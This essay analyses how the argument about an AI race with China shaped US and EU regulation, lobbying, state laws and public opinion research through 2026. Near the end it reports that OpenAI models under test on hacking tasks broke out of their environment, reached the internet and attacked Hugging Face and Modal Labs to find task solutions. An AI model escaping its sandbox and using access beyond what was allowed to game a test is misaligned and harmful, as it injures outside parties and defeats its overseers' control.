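Companies had used the race argument against older kinds of regulation. In a 2023 report, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, traced its use in debates over antitrust and privacy law and in requests for public money.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook, argued in a 2021 paper that four antitrust bills would threaten national security, partly because limits on mergers would bind American companies but not their foreign rivals. Twelve former senior defence officials then signed a letter with a similar argument, and Politico found that all twelve had ties to organisations linked to the big technology companies. Congress passed none of the four bills. In 2022 the US Chamber of Commerce made the same kind of argument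 against a federal privacy bill, which also failed.

In a July 2021 executive order, however, President Biden used foreign competition as an argument *for* antitrust enforcement, calling more competition at home the right answer to "the rising power of foreign monopolies". People thus used the argument about rivals to support opposite conclusions about antitrust, as they later did about chips. The AI Now Institute points out that China had tightened its data protection laws and taken antitrust action against Alibaba and Tencent, which weakens the claim that American companies face rivals without rules.

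The AI Now Institute is a critic of the industry, and its evidence is a collection of examples. They show how often lobbyists used the race argument but not how many votes it changed. The institute's later *AI Arms Race 2.0* reports that companies that had used the argument to resist regulation were now also using it to ask for state support.

To find out how such ideas circulated in the Senate's AI oversight hearings, Leach worked through 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses at six hearings, marked passages of one to six lines, and sorted them into themes. She found three beliefs that industry witnesses put forward and senators took up:

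- AI will bring tremendous benefits.
- AI is inevitable. Senator Richard Blumenthal said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen."
- American companies build AI that promotes the country's values and interests, a belief she calls "AI nationalism".

Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, gave an example of the third when he asked senators to weigh security worries against "preserving the U.S. lead". Senator Chris Coons worried that Chinese AI would reinforce the Communist Party's values, and wanted American AI to strengthen open markets and democracy. Leach also notices a contradiction in the industry's case. Its witnesses described AI as unstoppable, yet so fragile that anything beyond light regulation might stall it.

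Leach coded the testimony alone and gives no counts, so her study cannot show how often senators repeated the argument or whether they held it before the hearings. She also overstates the industry's presence. Technology companies employed eight of the 17 witnesses she lists for the first five hearings, and she files Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio partly under industry, although both had signed the pause letter. Some of her examples are not about a race. Rijul Gupta, who runs the company Deep Media, warned senators against copying Chinese regulation, which is different from warning that China will win.

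### Two proposals in 2024

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to test their most powerful models for safety before release. Andreessen Horowitz, Marc Andreessen's investment firm, paid for a website that urged Californians to oppose the bill because it would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

Newsom's veto gave the campaign the result it wanted, but his message explaining it made no argument about China. He objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of their use, and could miss smaller models that were just as dangerous. Companies had also warned that developers might leave California, which a governor has more reason to fear than Chinese dominance. Newsom may have heard the China argument in private, but the public record does not show that it determined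 his decision.

Two months later, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. This was probably the strongest official statement of the race framing until then, because it named AGI as the goal and asked for public money to get there first. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, also advised the head of Palantir, which sells AI software to the Pentagon. A year later Congress had not created the programme, and legislators could sound tough on China without paying for it.

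### What a new president could do alone

On his first day in office, 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. The next day Wang told Trump in a full-page Washington Post advertisement that "America Must Win the AI War" and linked to a five-point plan.

Sacks later cited DeepSeek's R1 as proof that Trump had been right. But DeepSeek released R1 on the day of the repeal, which the Republican Party had promised in its platform six months earlier, so R1 cannot have been the reason for it. The rival's success became a justification for the decision only afterward.

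In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance made the argument at a summit in Paris, warning that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". He also cautioned that authoritarian governments had used AI to strengthen their armies and surveillance. The United States declined to sign the summit's joint statement.

The administration then asked for advice on a national AI plan. In its March submission, OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". According to Transformer, the submission mentions China more than 30 times and cites it in every proposal, including those for faster data centre construction, more government use of AI and looser copyright limits on training data. Google wrote that in the global competition over AI, "policy decisions will determine the outcome".

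The administration published *Winning the Race*, its AI Action Plan, that July. The plan promised to remove regulations, speed up the building of AI infrastructure, buy more AI for the government and discourage state rules. OpenAI got much of what it had asked for, but the plan left out copyright. Krishnan had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael Kratsios, another of Trump's senior technology officials, had been a managing director at Scale AI, so they would probably have written a similar plan without OpenAI's submission.

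*AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes the plan as both deregulation and an assertion of federal influence over the whole AI industry, from chips to software, "primarily in the name of winning the geopolitical race with China". That brings American policy closer to China's. Officials may therefore use the race argument to direct what companies sell and to whom, including companies that used it to escape regulation.

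The European Union also retreated from some of its rules, though for more mixed reasons. In April 2025 the European Commission committed to making the EU a global leader in AI and stressed competitiveness. That November it proposed postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, which were due to apply from August 2026. The delay became law in July 2026 and moved the deadlines to December 2027 and August 2028. The case for it was based partly on competition with the United States and China, and partly on the fact that the technical standards companies needed to comply were late.

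### The fight over state laws

Opponents of state AI rules wanted preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI as part of a budget bill. Supporters of the moratorium warned that without it the United States would lose the AI arms race to China, according to Gilad Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. Senator Ted Cruz, who led the effort in the Senate, held a hearing that month called "Winning the AI Race".

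On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. This was a better test of the race argument than most, because the moratorium's supporters had made that argument openly and senators had to vote. But the margin exaggerates the opposition. Even Cruz voted for removal after a compromise on a shorter moratorium collapsed.

Republican legislators tried again in November to stop states from enforcing AI laws, as Quinlan reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025). After they failed, Trump issued an executive order in December directing the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and making states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. He justified the order partly by describing a race with adversaries for supremacy in AI. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center,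 replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

Congress came closer to a compromise in 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June proposal by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, to preempt state AI laws for three years. A group of 203 state legislators from 42 states objected. In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for risk disclosure, audits and incident reports.

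Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Trahan began rewriting the bill so that stricter state laws would survive. By the end of that month, Congress still had not passed a law preempting state AI rules.

The states kept legislating. Their main laws and bills on frontier models and AI safety stood as follows in early December 2026.

| State | Law or bill | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California | SB 53 | In force since January 2026 |
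| New York | RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois | SB 315 | Enacted |
| Connecticut | SB 5 | Signed in 2026 after the CCIA asked for a veto |
| Colorado | AI Act of 2024 | Replaced in May 2026 by a law based mainly on notices to consumers |
| Utah | HB 286 | Failed in the state senate in 2026 |

Newsom signed SB 53 a year after he vetoed SB 1047. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but they do not need permission to release a model. New York's RAISE Act is similar. Developers can already register with the state and must do so by the day the law takes effect, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring thinks the laws of California, New York and Illinois together amount to a de facto national standard for reporting safety measures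 and incidents (*New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit*, 2026).

These laws may have passed partly because the race argument is weak against them. A warning that delay will let China win is much more persuasive against a law that delays something. The industry's case had also changed by the end of 2026. Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Matt Schruers, the head of the CCIA, argued mainly that conflicting state rules were costly at a debate on 1 December. The Utah legislator Doug Fiefia responded to the idea of a three-year freeze by saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI", using the technology's speed as an argument for regulating sooner.

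Trump's decisions to revoke an order, publish a plan and approve chip sales are weak evidence that the race argument changed minds, because he didn't need to persuade anyone and he and his advisers already favoured these policies. Votes in legislatures are better evidence, because passing a bill usually requires winning over undecided members. The House accepted the moratorium, but the Senate rejected it. California's legislature passed both SB 1047 and SB 53.

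Fiefia's bill, Utah's HB 286, is a reason not to read too much into such results. It would have required public safety plans and incident reports, and it cleared a House committee without dissent. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the state senate's Republican majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill then failed. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes the episode. Republican senators had a partisan reason to go along with a Republican president, whatever they thought about China.

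### Election funds

Companies and investors also spent money to influence who would be elected to vote on these laws. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched Leading the Future, a super PAC, which is a fund that can spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money to candidates. It raised more than $100 million to support candidates with a "pro-AI agenda" and to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta set up two super PACs, one for California and one to support state candidates elsewhere who shared its views.

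The Meta-funded American Edge Project ran advertisements in 2025 about the race with China, and its chief executive warned that a "patchwork" of state laws would give China "an opportunity to surge ahead".

The funds put the race argument in front of millions of voters, but its effect would be hard to measure. A super PAC chooses which elections to enter, often backs candidates who were already likely to win, and can advertise about subjects other than AI. Legislators may also change their votes for fear that it will spend against them, which election results would not show. There is one small piece of evidence on the other side, which is that Fiefia's bill evidently did not ruin his career. Four months after the White House attacked it, he beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, though he may have won on other issues.

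### Would fewer rules help the United States win?

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the view that a country should drop its safety rules because gaining a month does more for national security than any rule could. This view assumes that technological leads last, that rules slow companies down a lot, and that getting ahead quickly makes a country safer. He thinks all three assumptions are false.

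He disputes the first with figures from Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025*, in which the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. If a lead disappears that fast, a country gains little by giving up safety for it. But a gap in test scores is a rough measure, and estimates from 2026 still put Chinese models some months behind. Kyle Chan of Brookings told a House committee in April 2026 that they trailed by "several months or more", which he blamed on American export controls and a shortage of capital.

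Chan's explanation suggests that leads can last longer than Abiri allows, but it doesn't help the case for deregulation. If America is ahead because it has more chips and more money, it would stay ahead with a few more safety rules. Short leads are worth less, as Abiri argues, but they are also easier to lose, so a rule that delayed American developers by six months could put China in front.

How much the rules cost therefore matters more. Abiri relies largely on evidence from environmental regulation. He cites a 2017 review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, which found that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness and can encourage cleaner technology. He overstates the effect of such standards when he writes that they "created Tesla and BYD", since both companies also depended on subsidies, cheaper batteries and good engineers. Rules for cars are also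 only a loose guide to rules for AI.

There is good evidence that regulation can reduce innovation. Rebecca Janssen and three co-authors studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store before and after the EU's main privacy law, the GDPR, took effect in 2018. They found that the law drove about a third of the apps out of the store and halved the number of new ones. Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen estimated that French labour rules that apply only to companies with at least 50 employees reduce innovation across the economy by about 5%.

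Lobbyists use much larger numbers. The CCIA's chief economist estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035 (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption, so nearly the whole estimate depends on his assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption and how much AI raises productivity.

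Schruers is more convincing about conflicting rules. Some states require websites to verify users' ages while restricting how they collect the personal information they would use to do it. A small company may find it cheaper to leave such a state than to comply.

The studies of privacy and labour law are strong evidence against broad rules that fall on small companies. They are much weaker evidence against the frontier AI laws, which put their main duties on a handful of very large developers. Utah's bill, for example, reserved its heaviest duties for companies that earn at least $500 million a year. If a law of this kind took up 1% of a large developer's effort and slowed its progress by the same proportion, the developer would lose less than four days a year. But a law that held back every new model for three months of outside tests could use up most of a four-month lead in released products,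 though the developer could keep working on its next model in the meantime.

In May 2023 Altman said that OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act. He withdrew the threat within days, and OpenAI stayed. This is some evidence on whether regulation drives companies away, and lawmakers who hear that a rule will do so should check whether companies followed through on their last such warning.

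Abiri considers the third premise over three periods. In the near term, he worries most about cyberattacks and mass-produced misinformation, and he thinks disclosure and liability rules could reduce them. In the medium term, he fears that AI models will help small groups make biological weapons, and in the long term, that developers will lose control of AGI. In all three periods, a country that removes its safeguards exposes its own people first.

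Speed can still improve security. An army gains an advantage by adopting useful AI before its rival does, and a country whose experts get a powerful model first can use it to repair weaknesses in its computer networks before others attack them. But an army can adopt AI faster without letting developers skip their safety tests, and the experts can start their repairs before the public gets the model. Some rules also protect AI companies' lead over China. A law that forced the companies to guard their models better against theft would slow them down a little and China considerably more.

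Export controls are the plainest example of such a rule, and one of the most expensive AI regulations the United States has imposed on its own companies. When officials began to require licences for the H20 in 2025, Nvidia took a multibillion-dollar charge for unsold stock, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*. Politicians who support those controls already accept that a costly rule can be worth having during a race, so when they oppose a safety law, they need to show that this particular law costs more than it is worth.

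## What experiments and polls show about voters and officials

In the few randomised experiments, messages about competition with China were no more persuasive to voters or legislators than other messages. Many people in Washington nevertheless believe that the China argument works. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer. In most polls, Americans want their country to lead in AI but prefer safety rules when they have to choose between the two.

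### Telling people to stay ahead of China

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran an early experiment, published in 2019 as *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. All 2,000 American respondents read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning, with the United States and China spending billions on surveillance, autonomous weapons and cyber operations. One group, chosen at random, read nothing more. Each of the other three groups also read a short news article:

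- The United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, with a quotation from a senior National Security Council official.
- The arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk.
- The arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

Everyone then rated two statements. The first was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The second was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some of its own advantages.

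The article about staying ahead and the one quoting Hawking barely changed the answers. The article quoting Musk reduced agreement with military investment "by 27%". This could mean that average agreement fell by 27%, that the share of people who agreed fell by 27 percentage points, or that the average answer fell by 0.27 points on the answer scale. The last reading is the most likely, because the survey's *Appendix C* reports the effects of other experiments in scale points, though it has no table of effects for this one. It is also the smallest effect of the three, equivalent to about one reader in four moving one step down the scale, for example from agreeing to being neutral.

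Oddly, only one of the two articles about war had an effect. Perhaps Musk was more persuasive than Hawking, or the appeal to common humanity distracted readers from the danger. The result could also be due to chance. Three articles and two statements made six comparisons, and at the usual 5% standard, six independent comparisons would produce at least one false positive about a quarter of the time.

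A bigger problem for judging the race framing is that the comparison group had also read that an arms race was beginning. Zhang and Dafoe therefore measured only the effect of adding a call to win. Hearing that there is a race could have a larger effect, which they did not measure.

On average, respondents weakly agreed with both investing and cooperating. They did not treat the two as opposites, since their answers to the two statements were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.05, where −1 would mean complete opposition). Among those who read Musk's warning, the correlation was −0.12, so they were slightly more inclined to see a conflict.

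### What legislators clicked on

Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, tested messages about AI policy on state legislative offices. In late 2021, with help from an AI think tank, they emailed more than 7,300 offices, randomly assigning one of six versions to each. Some emails told a story, some gave expert information with a fact sheet, and some only described the think tank. Each used either an economic and geopolitical frame or a social and ethical one. One story was about growing competition between the United States and China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software.

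Emails with stories raised engagement by 34%, and those with expert information raised it by 28%, compared with emails that only described the think tank. Schiff and Schiff had expected expertise to matter more on such a technical subject. They were also surprised that the ethical frame did as well as the economic one among legislators of both parties. The economic frame mentioned China, so it should have done better if mentioning China were especially persuasive to officials.

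"Engagement" here meant clicking on a link, or registering for or attending a webinar that December. The percentages are relative, so if 100 in a thousand offices had responded to the plain email, 134 in a thousand would have responded to a story. A click takes little effort, and an aide may have made it. Someone might also open a story about China to argue with it. The experiment shows what gets legislators' attention, but not what changes their votes. It also took place a year before ChatGPT's release, and offices in states that had not yet legislated on AI responded more. Many more states have since passed AI laws, so the same emails might have less effect today.

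### Whether Congress follows the public

If voters cared about an AI race first and politicians followed, race talk in Congress should rise when race talk among the public does. Schiff's 2024 study tested this with Twitter posts about AI from 2017 to 2019, 4.9 million by the public and 1,477 by members of Congress. He used a statistical model that accounts for trends in each series, so growth in both over the same years would not by itself look like influence. The table shows how many more posts members of Congress wrote in a week when public posting was higher by one standard deviation, a measure of how much it normally varies.

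| Subject of the posts | Usual weekly posts by Congress | Extra posts | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in general | 6.66 | 1.49 | 22% |
| Innovation | 2.28 | 0.46 | 20% |
| Ethics | 1.98 | 0.26 | 13% (not statistically significant) |
| Competition | 0.81 | 0.03 | 4% (not statistically significant) |

Congress seems to have followed the public on AI in general and on innovation, but not on competition. New York Times coverage did not predict talk of competition in Congress either. That talk grew quickly over those three years, so members probably picked it up elsewhere. Schiff suggests they may have listened to military and geopolitical experts, which would fit the influence of the AI commission that Eric Schmidt chaired from 2018.

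This is weaker evidence than an experiment, as Schiff warns, because some outside event could have prompted both the public and Congress to post. Members of Congress wrote only 187 posts about competition in three years, so a modest influence would be easy to miss. People who use the hashtag "#AI" are also an unusual sample of the public.

### Asking about leadership alone

In March and April 2025, RAND asked 2,000 American adults how important it was that the United States "be the world leader in AI development and use". On a scale from 0 to 10, 72% answered 6 or higher and 37% answered 10. Asked how concerned they would be if China led, 72% again answered 6 or higher. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) gives "a resounding yes" to the question of whether the public agrees with the White House that AI is "a must-win domain of strategic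 competition".

That conclusion is too strong, because the two questions did not mention winning or anything Americans might have to give up to lead. People who knew more about AI also cared more about American leadership, but they were no more worried about China. RAND sensibly takes this to mean that many of them see AI mainly as an opportunity.

*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports that 78% of respondents to the same survey gave at least 6 out of 10 when rating how important it is for a responsible body to monitor and oversee the most capable AI systems. This 78% and the 72% who gave American leadership a high rating add up to 150%, so at least half of the respondents must have rated both highly.

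RAND also asked whom people would trust most to manage and operate advanced AI. The most common answer was "none of the above." Among those who chose some form of governance, more than half picked a multinational partnership or a partnership between government and business. People more worried about Chinese dominance were more likely to trust the US government or private firms, but they were not significantly less likely to choose a multinational partnership.

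A more recent poll produced a much lower figure than RAND's 72%, mostly because that figure includes only the stronger answers. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults from 22 to 28 June 2026. It found that 43% thought it extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI. Another 34% called it somewhat important, for a total of 77%. If RAND had counted only ratings of 9 and 10, its 72% would have been about 45%.

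Among Republicans, 54% called leadership in AI extremely or very important, compared with 34% of Democrats. The share was 56% among people aged 65 and over and 26% among those under 30. President Trump often talks about the race, so his supporters may have learned to care about it from him, or they may have wanted American dominance before he mentioned AI. The partisan gap therefore counts as an association under the grades of evidence set out earlier.

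Pew Research Center also found that 36% of Americans thought China was more advanced in AI, only 12% thought the United States was, and a third were not sure. Most published estimates put Chinese models some months behind American ones. If believing that a rival is ahead made people want speed whatever the downsides, polls that mention those downsides should still show strong support for speed.

American Compass, a conservative think tank, let poll respondents say that "AI is not a race", an option Pew did not offer. Overall, 54% called winning the race very or somewhat important, but the share was 39% among Democrats and 31% among Generation Z. Both groups were more likely to say that AI is not a race than to call winning it a "top priority". The two polls differ in other ways too, but a question about how important it is to lead cannot identify people who reject the idea of a race.

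### Asking people to choose

Some pollsters have made people choose between speed and safety. TIME reported a June 2024 poll by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for slower AI development. The polling company Change Research asked about the choice in 2025 (*How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation*) and again in 2026. Swartz (2026) describes the 2026 results in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*.

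| Poll | The choice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June 2024, 1,040 Americans | A "careful controlled approach" that keeps dangerous tools from terrorists and adversaries, or moving as fast as possible to be first | 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred the careful approach |
| The same poll | Using the American lead to stop any country from building powerful AI, or building it as fast as possible to outpace China | 50% to 23% |
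| Change Research, March 2025, 2,299 registered voters | Strict rules "even if it slows innovation", or fewer rules even if AI becomes riskier | 62% to 20% |
| Change Research, April 2026, 2,702 registered voters | Whether to have stricter rules even if China might take the lead | A majority for stricter rules |

The AI Policy Institute's first question barely offers a trade-off, because it mentions the benefit of the careful approach, protection from terrorists and hostile countries, but no drawbacks. Almost anyone would choose that approach, including people who want America to win a race. An opponent could get a very different result by asking whether Washington should "keep America ahead" or "let China build extremely powerful AI first", which would leave out the drawbacks of speed.

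The second question is stranger because its cautious option has the United States using its lead to prevent *every* country from building powerful AI, which requires both American dominance and restraint. Someone who chose it might strongly support export controls and still oppose any slowdown by American companies.

In March 2025, Change Research asked a fairer question, which gave a drawback for each option but did not mention China. When the April 2026 question did mention China, a majority still preferred stricter rules, and more Republicans supported regulation than opposed it. Voters in these polls did care about China. In March 2025, 65% called preserving the American lead a worthwhile goal, including 53% of Democrats and 80% of Republicans.

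*AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports a survey for the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations with a direct interest in AI rules. More people supported guardrails than thought it important for America to lead China in technology. Respondents could agree with both statements, so the survey does not show which goal they would give up.

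### Asking again after mentioning China

One poll suggests that the race argument changes minds. America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, asked Americans whether they preferred policies that limit rapid AI development or policies that allow it, then asked again after they had considered the threat from China. It also asked whether the Chinese Communist Party leading in AI was a greater danger than rapid development at home, and whether they trusted the party to keep an agreement on limits. Only 43% said a Chinese lead was the greater danger, but 74% did not trust the party to keep an agreement.

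| Preference | Before considering China | After considering China |
|---|---|---|
| Fast development | 19% | 33% |
| Limits on development | 66% | 50% |

Support for fast development rose by 14 percentage points after respondents heard about China, but the poll was not an experiment. Every respondent heard about China, so there was no control group to show how answers would have changed otherwise. Some people change an answer simply because they have had more time to think. A series of questions about China may also lead some to guess what answer the pollster expects.

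An experiment would have divided people at random and asked half of them about something neutral before repeating the question. If, for example, support for speed in that half had risen from 19% to 25%, the message about China would account for 8 points of the 14-point rise. The message's true effect could be anywhere from zero to more than 14 points.

The result is still the best sign that the argument has some effect on voters, and it is compatible with the small effect that Zhang and Dafoe found. Zhang and Dafoe's respondents had all heard about a race before giving their opinion, and they rated military investment rather than the speed of AI development. But even after considering only one side of the case, New Majority's respondents preferred limits by 50% to 33%. To win over a majority, the argument would have to work much better in everyday life, where people also hear the case for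 caution, than it did in the questionnaire.

### A choice between invented laws

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026, *Governing Artificial Intelligence*) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. They used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between invented options whose features the researchers vary at random.

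Each person saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each about workplaces, policing and warfare. Each proposal had a purpose (strengthening people's safety against AI harms, or strengthening innovation), an author (governments or technology firms) and a level (national or international). For example, one pair might contain a national safety law written by a government and an international innovation policy written by technology firms. Researchers can infer from people's choices how much each feature matters to them, which people rarely say outright. Because the features are combined at random, researchers can compare how often people choose safety proposals and innovation proposals, and attribute the difference to the proposals' purpose.

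People chose safety proposals about 56% of the time and innovation proposals about 44%. This 12-point difference was about four times as large as for either of the other features. It understates the preference for safety, because in about 43% of pairs both proposals had the same purpose. When the purposes differed, people must have chosen safety by roughly 60% to 40%. That margin is clear, but much narrower than the 62% to 20% in the Change Research poll.

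The preference for safety was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States, and weakest in India and China. In China it was too small to be statistically significant. People in China and the United States were less keen on international rules than people in the other five countries. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference. A sense of rivalry might explain this, but so might the many other differences between these two countries and the rest.

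None of the proposals mentioned a rival country, so the study measures how people weigh safety against innovation, but not how they weigh it against losing to China. The questions about warfare come closest to testing this, because people first read that AI could bring a battlefield advantage. They preferred safety on those questions about as strongly as on the ones about workplaces and policing.

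Highly educated people with high incomes and managerial or professional jobs favoured safety less strongly than everyone else. This may help explain why governments and the public disagree, since most officials and legislators come from that group, though Lundgren and Tallberg did not survey them separately.

### How the question makes the trade-off

People can want their country to lead in AI and still choose safety when the two conflict. Most say yes when pollsters ask only about leadership, because they don't have to give anything up, but many choose something else when the question includes a tradeoff. A politician who cites RAND's 72% and a critic who cites Change Research's 62% can therefore both be right about public opinion.

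But a forced choice can also imply a conflict that does not exist. Asking whether people want stricter rules "even if" China might take the lead implies that the rules would make that more likely, but laws like California's SB 53 would probably slow developers very little. Voters who choose rules may be willing to lose the lead, or may not believe that the rules would endanger it. The April 2026 question referred only to "potentially" losing the lead, so a person who took that to mean a 5% risk faced a different choice from one who took it to mean 50%.

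Pollsters could tell these people apart by stating how much of its lead the United States would lose. For example, they could ask whether voters would support three months of outside tests before each new model if the tests cut the US lead from six months to three. They could then vary the numbers to find where support falls below half.

Polls of this kind also do not measure how much respondents care. In Zhang and Dafoe's survey, Americans rated a US–China arms race about as important as a dozen other AI problems, from hiring bias to disease diagnosis (*Appendix C*). A legislator can safely ignore a preference that most voters hold but few vote on. This may be why industry-funded groups can use the China argument against rules that most voters say they want.

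### The missing experiment

No large experiment since ChatGPT's release appears to have randomly assigned people to see a message about a race with China and then measured their support for slowing AI down. The closest experiments are small and address different questions. Zhang and Zu's *International Competition and Technological Preferences* is about whose products to use rather than how fast to build them. It varied whether a technology was American or foreign, and whether the foreign country was a friend or a competitor. In a 2025 pilot with 199 Americans, respondents were less willing to have the government encourage a technology when it was foreign.

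*Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, a pilot study published on the website LessWrong, gave some participants a story in which China's AI had begun to improve itself and China was about to give it control of the Chinese military. These participants had to decide whether to authorise a military strike. They gave slightly higher estimates of cooperation than the other participants. The pilot had only 42 participants, who were not selected to represent the public, so its result does little more than justify a larger study.

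A useful experiment would need a group that hears nothing about a rival, which Zhang and Dafoe's experiment lacked. Other groups could read that China is close behind, that it is far behind, or that the technology endangers both countries. Some people should read opposing messages together, since voters rarely hear only one side. The researchers could ask about a specific delay, then repeat the question a few weeks later to see whether any effect lasted. This would cost little more than an ordinary poll. Testing legislators would be harder because there are far fewer of them, but Schiff and Schiff's email experiment shows that it is possible, and researchers could compare the legislators' later votes as well as their clicks.

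## 2025 and 2026: calls to slow down from inside the industry

None of the experiments on race messages tested the people who build AI. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed a letter asking for a slowdown. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI backed the idea in September, and both companies paused some of their training. Very few of these people denied that there was a race. They mostly wanted a way to slow every competitor at once. Dario Amodei, who made the most detailed proposal, also wanted to keep China behind.

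### A proposed ban and a withdrawn promise

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 called for a conditional ban but did not mention China or a race. That probably made it easier to sign, but it did not address what happens if one country keeps the ban and another breaks it, which an advocate of racing would ask first. Its most prominent scientific signatories, such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, worked outside the leading AI companies.

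Four months later, Anthropic moved in the other direction. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety rules, had included a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge and centered on safety roadmaps and risk reports instead. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

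The argument for the change is that if a careful developer stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones will build the same AI. But a company that pauses only when it is well ahead will pause only when doing so does little harm to its position. When rivals are close, which is when Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts the least safety, the policy lets Anthropic continue. If every developer adopted the same condition, none of them would have to pause in a close race. OpenAI's Charter had covered the opposite situation, with a promise to stop competing if a careful rival came close to AGI first.

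### The July letter

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. The models broke out of the test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They had inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to the tasks, according to OpenAI's account in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The attack lasted four days and also targeted another company, Modal Labs, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms*.

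About a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter that more than 1,200 people eventually signed. The signers included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and senior staff at Google. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI research.

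The signatories asked for a way to slow AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI, complained in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that many opponents ignored this distinction. He also thought it explained how the organisers got so many signatures, since people could sign without believing that the time to slow down had come. Personal comments on the letter's website support this explanation. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was in a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and had to slow down together to survive. According to The Decoder, Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

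The signatories accept that there is a race. They wrote that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration. They described a collective action problem, in which no developer wants to be the only slow one. They did not name China or claim that the winner would dominate anyone. The letter is harder to dismiss than the 2023 pause letter because the objection that "China won't stop" is already one of its premises.

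It also made the letter easy to support. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, quotes approving statements from OpenAI and Anthropic, neither of which had to change anything it was doing. Meta declined to comment. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, noticed the gap between support and action and asked the laboratories to start designing the tools themselves before the government got involved.

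### Zuckerberg's case for many winners

Mark Zuckerberg answered on 10 August with a 6,500-word essay, *The Future is for Everyone*. He rejects the idea that AI is so dangerous that only a few institutions should control it, and argues that safety comes from a balance of power. Sunnetci (2026), in *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg warns against concentration of power*, reports that he wants several competing AI systems to check one another and wants the government to help protect critical infrastructure without delaying new models. Zuckerberg also warned that slowing American AI unnecessarily could weaken the country's lead over China.

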